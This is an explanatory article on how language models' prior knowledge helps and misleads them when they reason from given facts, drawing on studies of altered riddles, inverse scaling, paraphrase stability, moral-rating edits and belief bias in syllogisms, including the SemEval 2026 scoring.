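# How prior knowledge helps and misleads language models when they reason from given facts

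## Prior knowledge and given facts in a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. When it answers a question, it draws on both prior knowledge and given facts. Prior knowledge is the facts, typical patterns and standard solutions it learned in training. Given facts are what the user has written or attached about the case. The two usually agree. When they don't, the model sometimes produces an override, which is an answer based on prior knowledge even though the given facts call for a different one.

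*Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a comparison of language models with human problem-solvers, includes an old riddle that goes roughly like this. A father and son are in a traffic accident. The father dies, and the son goes to hospital, where the surgeon sees him and cries out, "it is my son!" How can this be? The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In an altered version, a boy arrives at the hospital after an accident, and the surgeon, who is the boy's father, refuses to operate on his own son. Who is the surgeon? Researchers who study medical reasoning have found that some models still reply "the boy's mother", which is the answer to the original riddle, even though the question states that the surgeon is the father.

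### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The procedure does not separate facts from habits of phrasing, so the model learns both the boiling point of water and the punchline of the surgeon riddle through small adjustments to the same parameters. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's prior knowledge as its expectations about how likely particular sequences of tokens are. Developers usually then train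 the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

In ordinary use, a language model's parameters stay fixed, while the prompt, the text that the model receives and has to continue, changes from one question to the next. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the information that training has stored in the parameters from the information in the prompt. An override occurs when the model follows the information in its parameters but should have followed the prompt.

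A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Suppose that after the altered riddle a model gives "mother" a probability of 0.8 and "father" 0.2 (invented numbers). The odds are 4 to 1 for "mother", and the natural logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is about 1.4. Log-odds of zero would mean that the two answers are equally probable, and a negative value would mean that "father" is more probable. Researchers often prefer this measure to counting right and wrong answers, because a fact in the prompt can change the probabilities considerably without changing the model's answer. If rewording the riddle lowered "mother" to 0.55 and raised "father" to 0.45, "mother" would still be the most probable answer, but the log-odds would have dropped to 0.2.

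Models can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so writing that the surgeon is the father can change the probabilities of the final answer. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought by default, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct final answers, for example.

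### Why a model cannot do without prior knowledge

Even a better model would need prior knowledge, because questions often leave out facts needed to answer them. Solving the original surgeon riddle requires knowing that a child has more than one parent, that dead men do not operate, and that women can be surgeons, none of which the text states. Similarly, someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't say that it is a hen's egg, that the kitchen is not at high altitude, or that the egg is for eating. A model that makes the usual assumptions will be right nearly every time, and it would be useless if it made none. Lampinen and colleagues describe broadly accurate prior knowledge as the purpose of training general models, since it lets a model learn a new task quickly.

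The same memory can help a model answer one question and mislead it on another. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a second version without the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, again on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, all running without extended reasoning, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones.

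Fascendini and colleagues then measured how well each model had memorised each genuine riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised better (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no relation) and less likely to solve its altered version (0.76). This is only a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. But we would expect this pattern if models gave the memorised answer to both versions, because that answer is wrong for the altered one.

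### The usual reading against the actual wording

Is an override always unreasonable? Not obviously. People misquote things, and somebody who types the altered surgeon riddle may well have meant the original. How seriously to take that possibility is a question about probabilities, and Bayes' rule answers it. Let O stand for "the writer means the original riddle", A for "the writer means the altered one", and T for the text as it actually reads. In odds form the rule is

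P(O | T) / P(A | T) = [P(O) / P(A)] × [P(T | O) / P(T | A)]

The left side is how much more likely the original riddle is than the altered version, given the text. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how often people mean the original rather than the altered version, before considering the wording. The second factor compares how probable this exact wording is under each intention.

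As an illustration, suppose 999 people mean the original for every one who means the altered version. Suppose also that 1% of those who mean the original write the altered text by mistake, while everyone who means the altered version writes it correctly. When the altered text appears, the odds that the writer meant the original are then 999 × 0.01, or about 10 to 1, so "mother" is the better guess even though the text has "father". If the error rate is 0.01% instead, the odds are 999 × 0.0001, or about 1 to 10, and "father" is the better guess. In log-odds, the prior contributes +6.9 in both cases, while the wording contributes −4.6 in the first and −9.2 in the second. The two readings are equally likely at an error rate of about one in a thousand.

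So the same rule, with the same prior, can lead a model to override the wording or to read it correctly, depending on how reliable the wording is assumed to be. That assumption should vary with the kind of change. Dropping a letter by accident is common, but a whole clause that identifies the surgeon as the boy's father is hard to produce by accident, so a slip rate of 1% looks far too high here. A model can also answer the question as written and add that a well-known riddle has a different answer, though the calculation can make this third option easy to overlook.

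Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that the models they tested are statistically rational to look for a trick if nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that calling this rational makes no difference, because the models still do not check whether the content calls for a trick. This reply seems to dismiss the defence a little too quickly, since applying Bayes' rule properly requires checking the content, on which the second factor depends. The defence can therefore be tested. If it is right, overrides should become rarer as the altered wording becomes harder to explain as a slip. Whether models really treat altered wording as a slip is an empirical question that the arithmetic cannot settle.

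### Stipulations and evidence

In the riddle, it is unclear what the writer meant. In other cases the meaning is clear but the statement looks false, and what a model should do depends on the statement's role.

Some statements are stipulations, premises that one accepts for the sake of the question. Lampinen and colleagues gave models the opening "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." and asked them to choose between two continuations, that seas are bigger than puddles or that they are smaller. Only "smaller" follows from the premise, and the real size of seas is irrelevant. McKenzie and colleagues used similar prompts. In one, they redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, so the correct answer was 4.

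Other statements are claims that somebody offers as evidence about the world. If a web page gave the value of π as 462, a sensible reader would conclude the page was wrong. Prior knowledge should count in judging such claims, and how much it should count depends on how reliable the source is and how sure one was beforehand. A newspaper report that a minister resigned this morning deserves more weight than a model's memory of last year's cabinet.

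Answering from prior knowledge is an error when the prompt clearly stipulates a fact, but when the prompt only makes a claim, it may be an error or good judgement. A test that scores every departure from the document as a failure will therefore mark some good judgement as wrong. Real prompts do not always make clear whether a statement is a stipulation or a claim, and a model has to use prior knowledge to work that out too.

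The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) relates models' tendency to favor prior knowledge over given facts to weak inhibitory control. In psychology, inhibitory control is the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation has changed. Conflicts between prior knowledge and given facts take several forms. In a content effect, a model reasons less accurately when the content of a problem conflicts with prior knowledge than when it agrees. In an altered puzzle, one detail of a well-known problem is changed, but the model still gives the stock solution. A counterfactual test keeps the type of task but changes a rule that usually holds, for example by swapping the meanings of two functions in a programming language. Some questions leave a requirement unstated because people take it for granted, and the model overlooks it by following a familiar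 rule of thumb. In a knowledge conflict, a document in the prompt contradicts what the model remembers. In medicine, a single unusual fact about a patient can make the standard answer wrong.

### Larger models and strong priors

The problem does not necessarily shrink as models grow. An early and fairly systematic sign of this came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. From the winning tasks, they derived four likely causes of the worse performance. They called one of these a strong prior, meaning that larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

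Four tasks fall under this heading. Redefine is the task that gives π a new value. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word, as in "absence makes the heart grow heavy". In Resisting Correction, it has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". The misspelling is surely a slip, but the instruction is to copy, so correcting it is wrong even if the model guesses the writer's intention correctly. Prompt Injection tests whether a model obeys a command inside a text that it should only copy or capitalise. Human annotators agreed with the intended answers on every sampled example of all four tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did worse than chance on Memo Trap. On Resisting Correction, extra training to follow instructions made performance fall more steeply with model size in two of the model families.

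In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. They report these accuracy percentages for the three strong-prior tasks that can be scored by accuracy. The columns give the number of parameters, and the last column adds one worked example to the prompt.

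| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 |

The decline reverses on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, though the largest model still scores below the smallest. On Redefine, the decline continues through the largest model. The smallest model's 54.6% on Memo Trap is close to chance because there are only two options, so part of the apparent loss of ability is a shift from guessing to consistently preferring the famous ending.

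A single worked example helped the largest model on all three tasks. Adding a chain of thought to that example raised accuracy further on two of them, from 65.9% to 82.5% on Memo Trap and from 65.3% to 71.4% on Redefine. However, the scoring also changed, from comparing the probabilities of fixed options to matching free text. The model evidently had some ability to use the given facts that the plain prompt did not bring out.

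Results for reasoning models are mixed but mostly better. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on three of the four strong-prior tasks, varying how long the models reasoned. On Resisting Correction, all three models improved with longer reasoning. On Redefine, Sonnet 4 improved while the OpenAI models stayed about level. The only decline was on Memo Trap, where the OpenAI models improved but Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning on than off, by about the same amount however long it reasoned. The experiment varied the length of reasoning within each model but not model size, so it doesn't show whether the original effect of size has gone away.

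## Stability under rewording and sensitivity to changed facts

Paraphrase stability means that a model's answer stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Sensitivity means that the answer changes when a fact that decides the question changes. Researchers test sensitivity with a matched pair, two prompts that differ in one fact that changes the right answer.

### Why neither property implies the other

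A model that answers "the boy's mother" to every version of the surgeon riddle is stable under rewording but insensitive to changed facts. The reverse also happens when a model tells two cases apart but changes its answer to one of them after someone rewords the question.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found both patterns in two OpenAI models from 2024. He used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it towards one person instead. GPT-4o-mini said "Yes" to pulling the lever in 88% to 100% of runs under four different wordings, but it also said "Yes" when the prompt swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its consistent answers may not reflect a firm opinion. This test works even though the trolley problem has no agreed answer, because the swap should change the word a model uses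 to express its view, whatever that view is.

The larger GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It distinguished pulling the lever from pushing a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but its answer about the lever depended heavily on phrasing. When the prompt only named the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered "Yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of runs and mostly declined or hedged. When the prompt described the situation in full, it answered "Yes" every time. It did not answer "Yes" to the push under any wording.

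This distinction is older than today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to each passage a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. The systems they tested often took their answer from that sentence. Jia and Liang called this overstability, the failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

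Two papers from 2020 introduced tests based on this distinction. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, presented CheckList, which includes invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, where an edit should shift the output in a known direction. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. The resulting group of near-identical items is called a contrast set.

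### Measuring sensitivity with matched pairs

Suppose a recipe calls for peanuts and a cook asks a model whether to leave them out. In one prompt the guest is allergic to peanuts, and in the other the guest is allergic to cats. Let p_A be the probability that the model answers "leave them out" when the deciding fact, the peanut allergy, is present. Let p_R be the probability of the same answer when the fact is removed. In practice, researchers estimate both by asking many times and averaging over many pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, define the following measures for a benchmark of requirements that a question leaves unstated, but they apply to any matched pair:

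- selectivity: S = p_A − p_R
- over-application: p_R
- omission: 1 − p_A
- balanced accuracy: ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two halves of the pair. Selectivity is 1 for a model that follows the fact perfectly and 0 for any model that ignores it.

Many tests contain only prompts in which the deciding fact is present, so the score they report is p_A. Its distance from balanced accuracy follows in three steps:

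p_A − balanced accuracy
= p_A − ½(1 + p_A − p_R)
= ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]
= ½(over-application − omission)

A one-sided test therefore flatters a model exactly when the model over-applies the fact more often than it omits it.

An invented model that always gives the cautious answer tells every cook to leave the peanuts out. Both p_A and p_R are 1, so omission is 0, over-application is 1, selectivity is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. The model would score 100% on a test made up only of guests with peanut allergies, which is too high by ½(1 − 0), or 50 percentage points. A second invented model says "leave them out" for 90% of the guests with a peanut allergy and 10% of the others. It scores 90% on the one-sided test, so it ranks below the first model, which never uses the guest's details. Its balanced accuracy is also 90%, matching its one-sided score because its two kinds of error are equally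 common and cancel in the formula.

Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Ignoring a peanut allergy can kill someone, while applying it where it isn't relevant spoils a dish. A cook might reasonably prefer an over-cautious model to a reckless one with the same balanced accuracy. But the cook should know that the model is cautious whether or not the facts call for it, which a score of 100% on the one-sided test doesn't reveal.

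Selectivity also does not measure stability. A model could have a selectivity of 0.5 because it distinguishes the two guests half the time however the cook phrases the question, or because it always distinguishes them in one phrasing and never in another. Telling these cases apart requires testing several wordings many times each.

### How far answers survive rewording

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did this with nine frontier models acting as agents in three simulated workplaces. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review before intervening. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, at five levels of severity, and ran each version 100 times.

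Some variation between paraphrases is only luck, so they subtract it. If s² is the variance of the action rate across paraphrases, p the average rate and n the number of runs per paraphrase, the variance they attribute to wording is

s² − p(1 − p)/n

or zero if the result is negative. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, chance alone contributes a variance of 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Differences of a few points between two wordings therefore mean little. The largest shift that Libert and colleagues report from wording alone is 99 points. They also tested whether models responded sensibly to rising stakes and to added facts that settled the dilemma, and no model met all of their conditions in all three scenarios. The 99 points are a maximum, though, and the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas in which both actions are defensible. A small push from the wording can tip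 a model more easily there than on a question with a clear answer.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest measurements for questions with known answers. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of questions and paraphrases and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. The models always generated their most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the differences in their answers.

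Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points when the most common result across all wordings replaced the result for the original wording. The mismatch rate, the share of questions where these two results differ, was often much larger. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3.

| Model and test | Original accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Mismatch rate (%) |
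|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3 | +0.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | −1.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 (competition problems) | 94.4 | −3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | −0.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 0.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, GSM8K | 83.1 | −1.7 | 11.4 |
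| Qwen-3 1.7B, MATH-500 | 80.7 | −4.4 | 11.9 |

On TruthfulQA, the small Qwen model's result changed on 23.1% of the questions, but its accuracy stayed the same because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. The highest rate of changed results in the study was 23.3%, from an even smaller model on MATH-500.

On the factual tests, however, Faghih and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a mismatch can also be a switch between answering wrongly and not answering. The small Qwen model was right on 1.1% of SimpleQA questions in the original wording and 0.6% by the most common result, so right answers gained or lost can account for at most 1.7 of its 21.8 points of mismatch. The rest must be switches between wrong answers and no answer. For the two mathematics tests, the results in the table are either right or wrong, so every mismatch is a right answer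 gained or lost.

Larger Qwen models gave more consistent answers than smaller ones, and a long chain of thought also helped, but neither made the answers fully consistent. Having a model paraphrase the question before answering raised the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models. The gains were small and came partly from models attempting more questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

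### What prior knowledge contributes to stability

When questions were reworded, GPT-4.1's answers changed least on school arithmetic, which it nearly always gets right, and most on obscure facts, most of which it cannot answer correctly. Well-learned material may produce steadier answers because any reasonable wording would lead to the same answer, but the tests differ in too many other ways to establish this. Firmly learned material can also keep a wrong answer steady, as in the surgeon riddle.

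Prior knowledge can also include the test questions themselves. A model that saw them during training may recognise a question by its wording and lose that advantage when the wording changes. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for this effect in MMLU, a widely published multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions in two ways, once as a plain paraphrase and once with the main person or thing described instead of named. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect descriptions.

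This is weak evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% on the original questions to 67.7% on its own paraphrases, which would be unexpected if it relied on memorised wording. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original questions, close to guessing among four options, so something other than a lack of knowledge probably caused the low score. The paper also gives the average accuracy on the original questions as 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another. A question that describes a person instead of naming them requires an extra step, so a lower score need not mean that the model had memorised the original.

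In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internal states instead of their answers. They trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using the numbers a model computes while processing each statement. Then they altered the statements by adding typos or extra punctuation, inverting the word order as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

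For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one at least 96% of the time when the statements were simple and in their original form. Separation worsened as perplexity rose, and most of the other models declined at a similar rate. The researchers retrained the classifiers on the altered text, so the drop cannot be due only to testing them on text unlike their training data. It suggests that some of what a model has learned about a fact is tied to the usual ways of writing it.

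How much a model has read about a subject seems to matter less. True and false statements about US history, which perplexity indicates is a familiar topic, became hard to separate after small changes, while those about electrical engineering, a less familiar topic, stayed easier to separate. Translation reduced this separation more than its perplexity would predict. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that Yoda's word order is far from how people actually rephrase things, so these results are better evidence of how models store facts than of how often an ordinary paraphrase will mislead them.

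### Small edits that change the meaning

When Haller and colleagues negated the statements, making true ones false and false ones true, the more flexible of their classifiers still separated true from false as well as before. Models' answers do not reverse as reliably when a statement is negated. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters how far they agreed with 239 policy statements, including one that event organisers should be able to request vaccination certificates. They also rewrote each statement in ways that kept its meaning, such as using the passive voice, and in ways that reversed it, such as adding "not".

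A model made an error if it changed sides after a rewrite that kept the meaning, or stayed on the same side after a rewrite that reversed the meaning. Among pairs where the model took a clear side both times, the error rate ranged from 0% to 27%, depending on the model and the rewrite, and was higher for reversals. The larger model in each family made fewer errors, but it also gave more neutral answers, and pairs with a neutral answer were not counted.

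A study by Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 actions correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, and some psychologists hoped that models could stand in for human participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues edited 30 of those actions slightly, sometimes by a single letter, to change their meaning. For example, they replaced "to shame him" with "to shave him" in an item about a person who cuts off a local elder's beard.

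They recruited 400 people in the United States, 374 of whom passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the edited actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, given the same instructions and a few rated examples. For the beard item, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

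On many of the other items, too, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when people's changed a lot. People rated campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and rightfully convicted ones at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini gave 3.86 and 3.81. People rated closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour at −2.36 and on an elderly mosquito at 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini gave both negative ratings, −3.47 and −3.28. It did respond to some edits. For example, its rating for trapping stray cats rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the cats were changed to rats.

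| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, edited items | Correlation between own original and edited ratings | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

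CENTAUR is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The extra training made little difference here.

The edits changed the meaning of the items, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and edited versions still correlate at 0.99, which would be an excellent result if the edits were only paraphrases. Its ratings of the edited items correlate with human ratings of those items at 0.53. This is no sign that it took the edits into account, because its ratings of the *original* items correlate with the same human ratings almost as well, at 0.52. For Llama, the corresponding correlations are 0.64 and 0.55, so it seems to have used the edits somewhat.

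The near-perfect agreement on the original items is also less impressive than it looks. People rated all 30 actions as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4, so a model that only sorted the actions into those two groups would correlate very highly with the human averages. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites another study in which model and human averages correlated almost perfectly even though the ratings themselves differed on most scenarios.

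Some of the experiment's pairs are not true matched pairs. Shortening the detour to give a friend a lift from an hour to a second hardly changed the average human rating (3.14 against 3.01), so a model is right not to react much to that edit. Moral ratings also have no correct answers to check against, and people disagreed more about the edited items than about the originals, which an average near zero can hide. The odd wording is a lesser concern. A model might take "shave" for a typo, but the instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, and "mosquito" is an unlikely typo for "neighbour".

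Thirty scenarios is also a small sample. After correction for multiple comparisons, Llama's 0.80 and CENTAUR's 0.83 did not differ significantly from the human 0.54, although a separate regression test found that both models responded to the edits differently from people. The results for the two GPT models are much clearer.

The most serious limitation is the choice of models. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old in 2025, GPT-4o-mini is small, and none of the four is a reasoning model. A search found no replications on models from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) also cites a more favourable result from Lutz and colleagues, who found that, with carefully designed prompts, some models approximated the spread of human answers on a range of social science tasks. However, a model can match that spread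 without being sensitive to a one-word change in a question.

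## Content effects in logical and causal reasoning

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true, and believable if the conclusion is true in the real world. Validity depends on the form of the argument and believability on its content, so all four combinations are possible. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each:

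| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone who judges form alone must give them the same verdict. Unlike a matched pair, they differ in nearly all their content but have the same right answer. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, such as calling the argument about roses valid because roses are in fact flowers.

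### Content effects in people

Psychologists described belief bias long before language models existed. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge whether syllogisms were valid. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

The selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, shows another kind of content effect. A participant sees four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choices are the D, because a number other than 3 on its back would break the rule, and the 7, because a D on its back would also break it. The 3 doesn't need to be turned over, since the rule allows any letter on its back. Most people choose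 the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

Many more people choose the correct cards when the cards stand for people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. The logic is the same, but knowing how age limits work leads people to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

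### The same tests on language models

Lampinen and colleagues published the founding study of these effects in language models as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024. They tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and gave people the same problems. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Each task had three versions. The content of one agreed with prior knowledge, the content of another conflicted with it (or, in the selection task, was arbitrary), and the third used nonsense words.

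The easiest task was to complete statements such as the one about puddles and seas. People and models did well on it, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. This result depended partly on the prompt. Without examples or instructions, content heavily influenced Chinchilla's answers, but a few worked examples made its accuracy nearly perfect, and even a simple instruction reduced the bias considerably.

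On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when the content supported the logic, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged arguments more by content than by logic. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla called nearly every nonsense argument valid.

In the selection task everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a guesser had a one-in-six chance of being right. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better on realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. When people made mistakes, they often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less and more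 often picked a card like the F, which cannot break the rule.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a resemblance to people in the models' confidence, which they measured as the gap in log-probability between a model's top two answers. On the completion task and the syllogisms, models were less confident when the conclusion conflicted with prior knowledge. They were also less confident on problems that took people longer, even when the analysis controlled for content and correctness.

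Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for content effects. Models may have learned to imitate faulty inferences in human-written text, or they may have learned to rely on content because most of their training text is believable, so relying on it improves their predictions. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The models tested are also now several generations old, and they chose among fixed answers without first writing out their reasoning.

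### A contest with 960 syllogisms

A newer test comes from SemEval, a long-running series in which teams try to solve the same language-processing problems. In Task 11 of the 2026 edition, systems must judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of whether they are plausible. One training item has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, so the right answer is "false". Other versions of the task add irrelevant premises, use 12 languages, or do both.

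The 960 training syllogisms in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) are split almost evenly by validity and believability: 240 are valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. The English test set for judging validity has 191 items.

The organisers' measure of the content effect compares accuracy across these four groups. Let A_VB be a model's accuracy in per cent on valid, believable arguments, A_IU its accuracy on invalid, unbelievable ones, and so on. The measure is the average of two gaps:

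- belief gap = ½(|A_VB − A_VU| + |A_IB − A_IU|)
- label gap = ½(|A_VB − A_IB| + |A_VU − A_IU|)
- content effect = ½(belief gap + label gap)

A high content effect need not mean belief bias. A model that called an argument valid exactly when its conclusion was believable would score 100, but a model that answered "invalid" to everything would still score 50 (a belief gap of 0 and a label gap of 100), even though content never influenced it. Akinfaderin and Diallo got a similar result when they had a language model translate each argument into logic and a formal solver judge it. Translation errors made the solver reject about half of the valid arguments, whether believable or not. The content effect was 26.3, with a belief gap of only about 2 points and a label gap of about 45.

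The contest ranks entries by a score that combines accuracy with the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), with both quantities in percentage points. At an accuracy of 95, the score is 95 if the content effect is 0 and about 34 if it is 5. Entering those 5 points as the fraction 0.05 would instead give about 91. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 92.10, a content effect of 10.63 and a score of 26.66, which fits the formula only in percentage points.

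The penalty grows fastest when the content effect is near zero. With about 48 test items in each group, a single mistake lowers one group's accuracy by about 2 points and raises the content effect from 0 to about 1. The score of an otherwise perfect entry would drop from 100 to about 58.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect chance alone produces. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy a (as a fraction) in all four groups, with N items in each. The difference between two measured accuracies then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100√(2a(1 − a)/N). The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so

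expected content effect ≈ 200√(a(1 − a)/(πN))

An unbiased model with 98% accuracy on the test set would have a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, which is enough to cut its score to less than half that of a perfect model. Kartáč and colleagues compared the contest's entries for the English validity task with simulated unbiased models and found that only four had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce.

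This baseline also helps with reading the results of plain models, which answered without the solvers and other corrections that teams added:

- Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 98.4% on the English test set, with a content effect of 2.1, according to Muhamad and colleagues. The formula gives about 2.0 for an unbiased model of that accuracy, so this result is no evidence of bias. The accuracy of 92.10 and content effect of 10.63 also came from this model, in an initial experiment on English data, so its performance was not always this good.
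- Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, reached 84.2% on 500 of the training items, with a content effect of 14.7, as Kartáč and colleagues report. Chance would give about 3.7 if the items are evenly balanced.
- Akinfaderin and Diallo tried two of Meta's Llama 4 models and Qwen3 32B with four prompts each on samples of 200 items. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 89.0% and the content effect from 3.5 to 13.7. At 85% accuracy chance would give about 5.7, so the lower values show no bias and the higher ones probably do.

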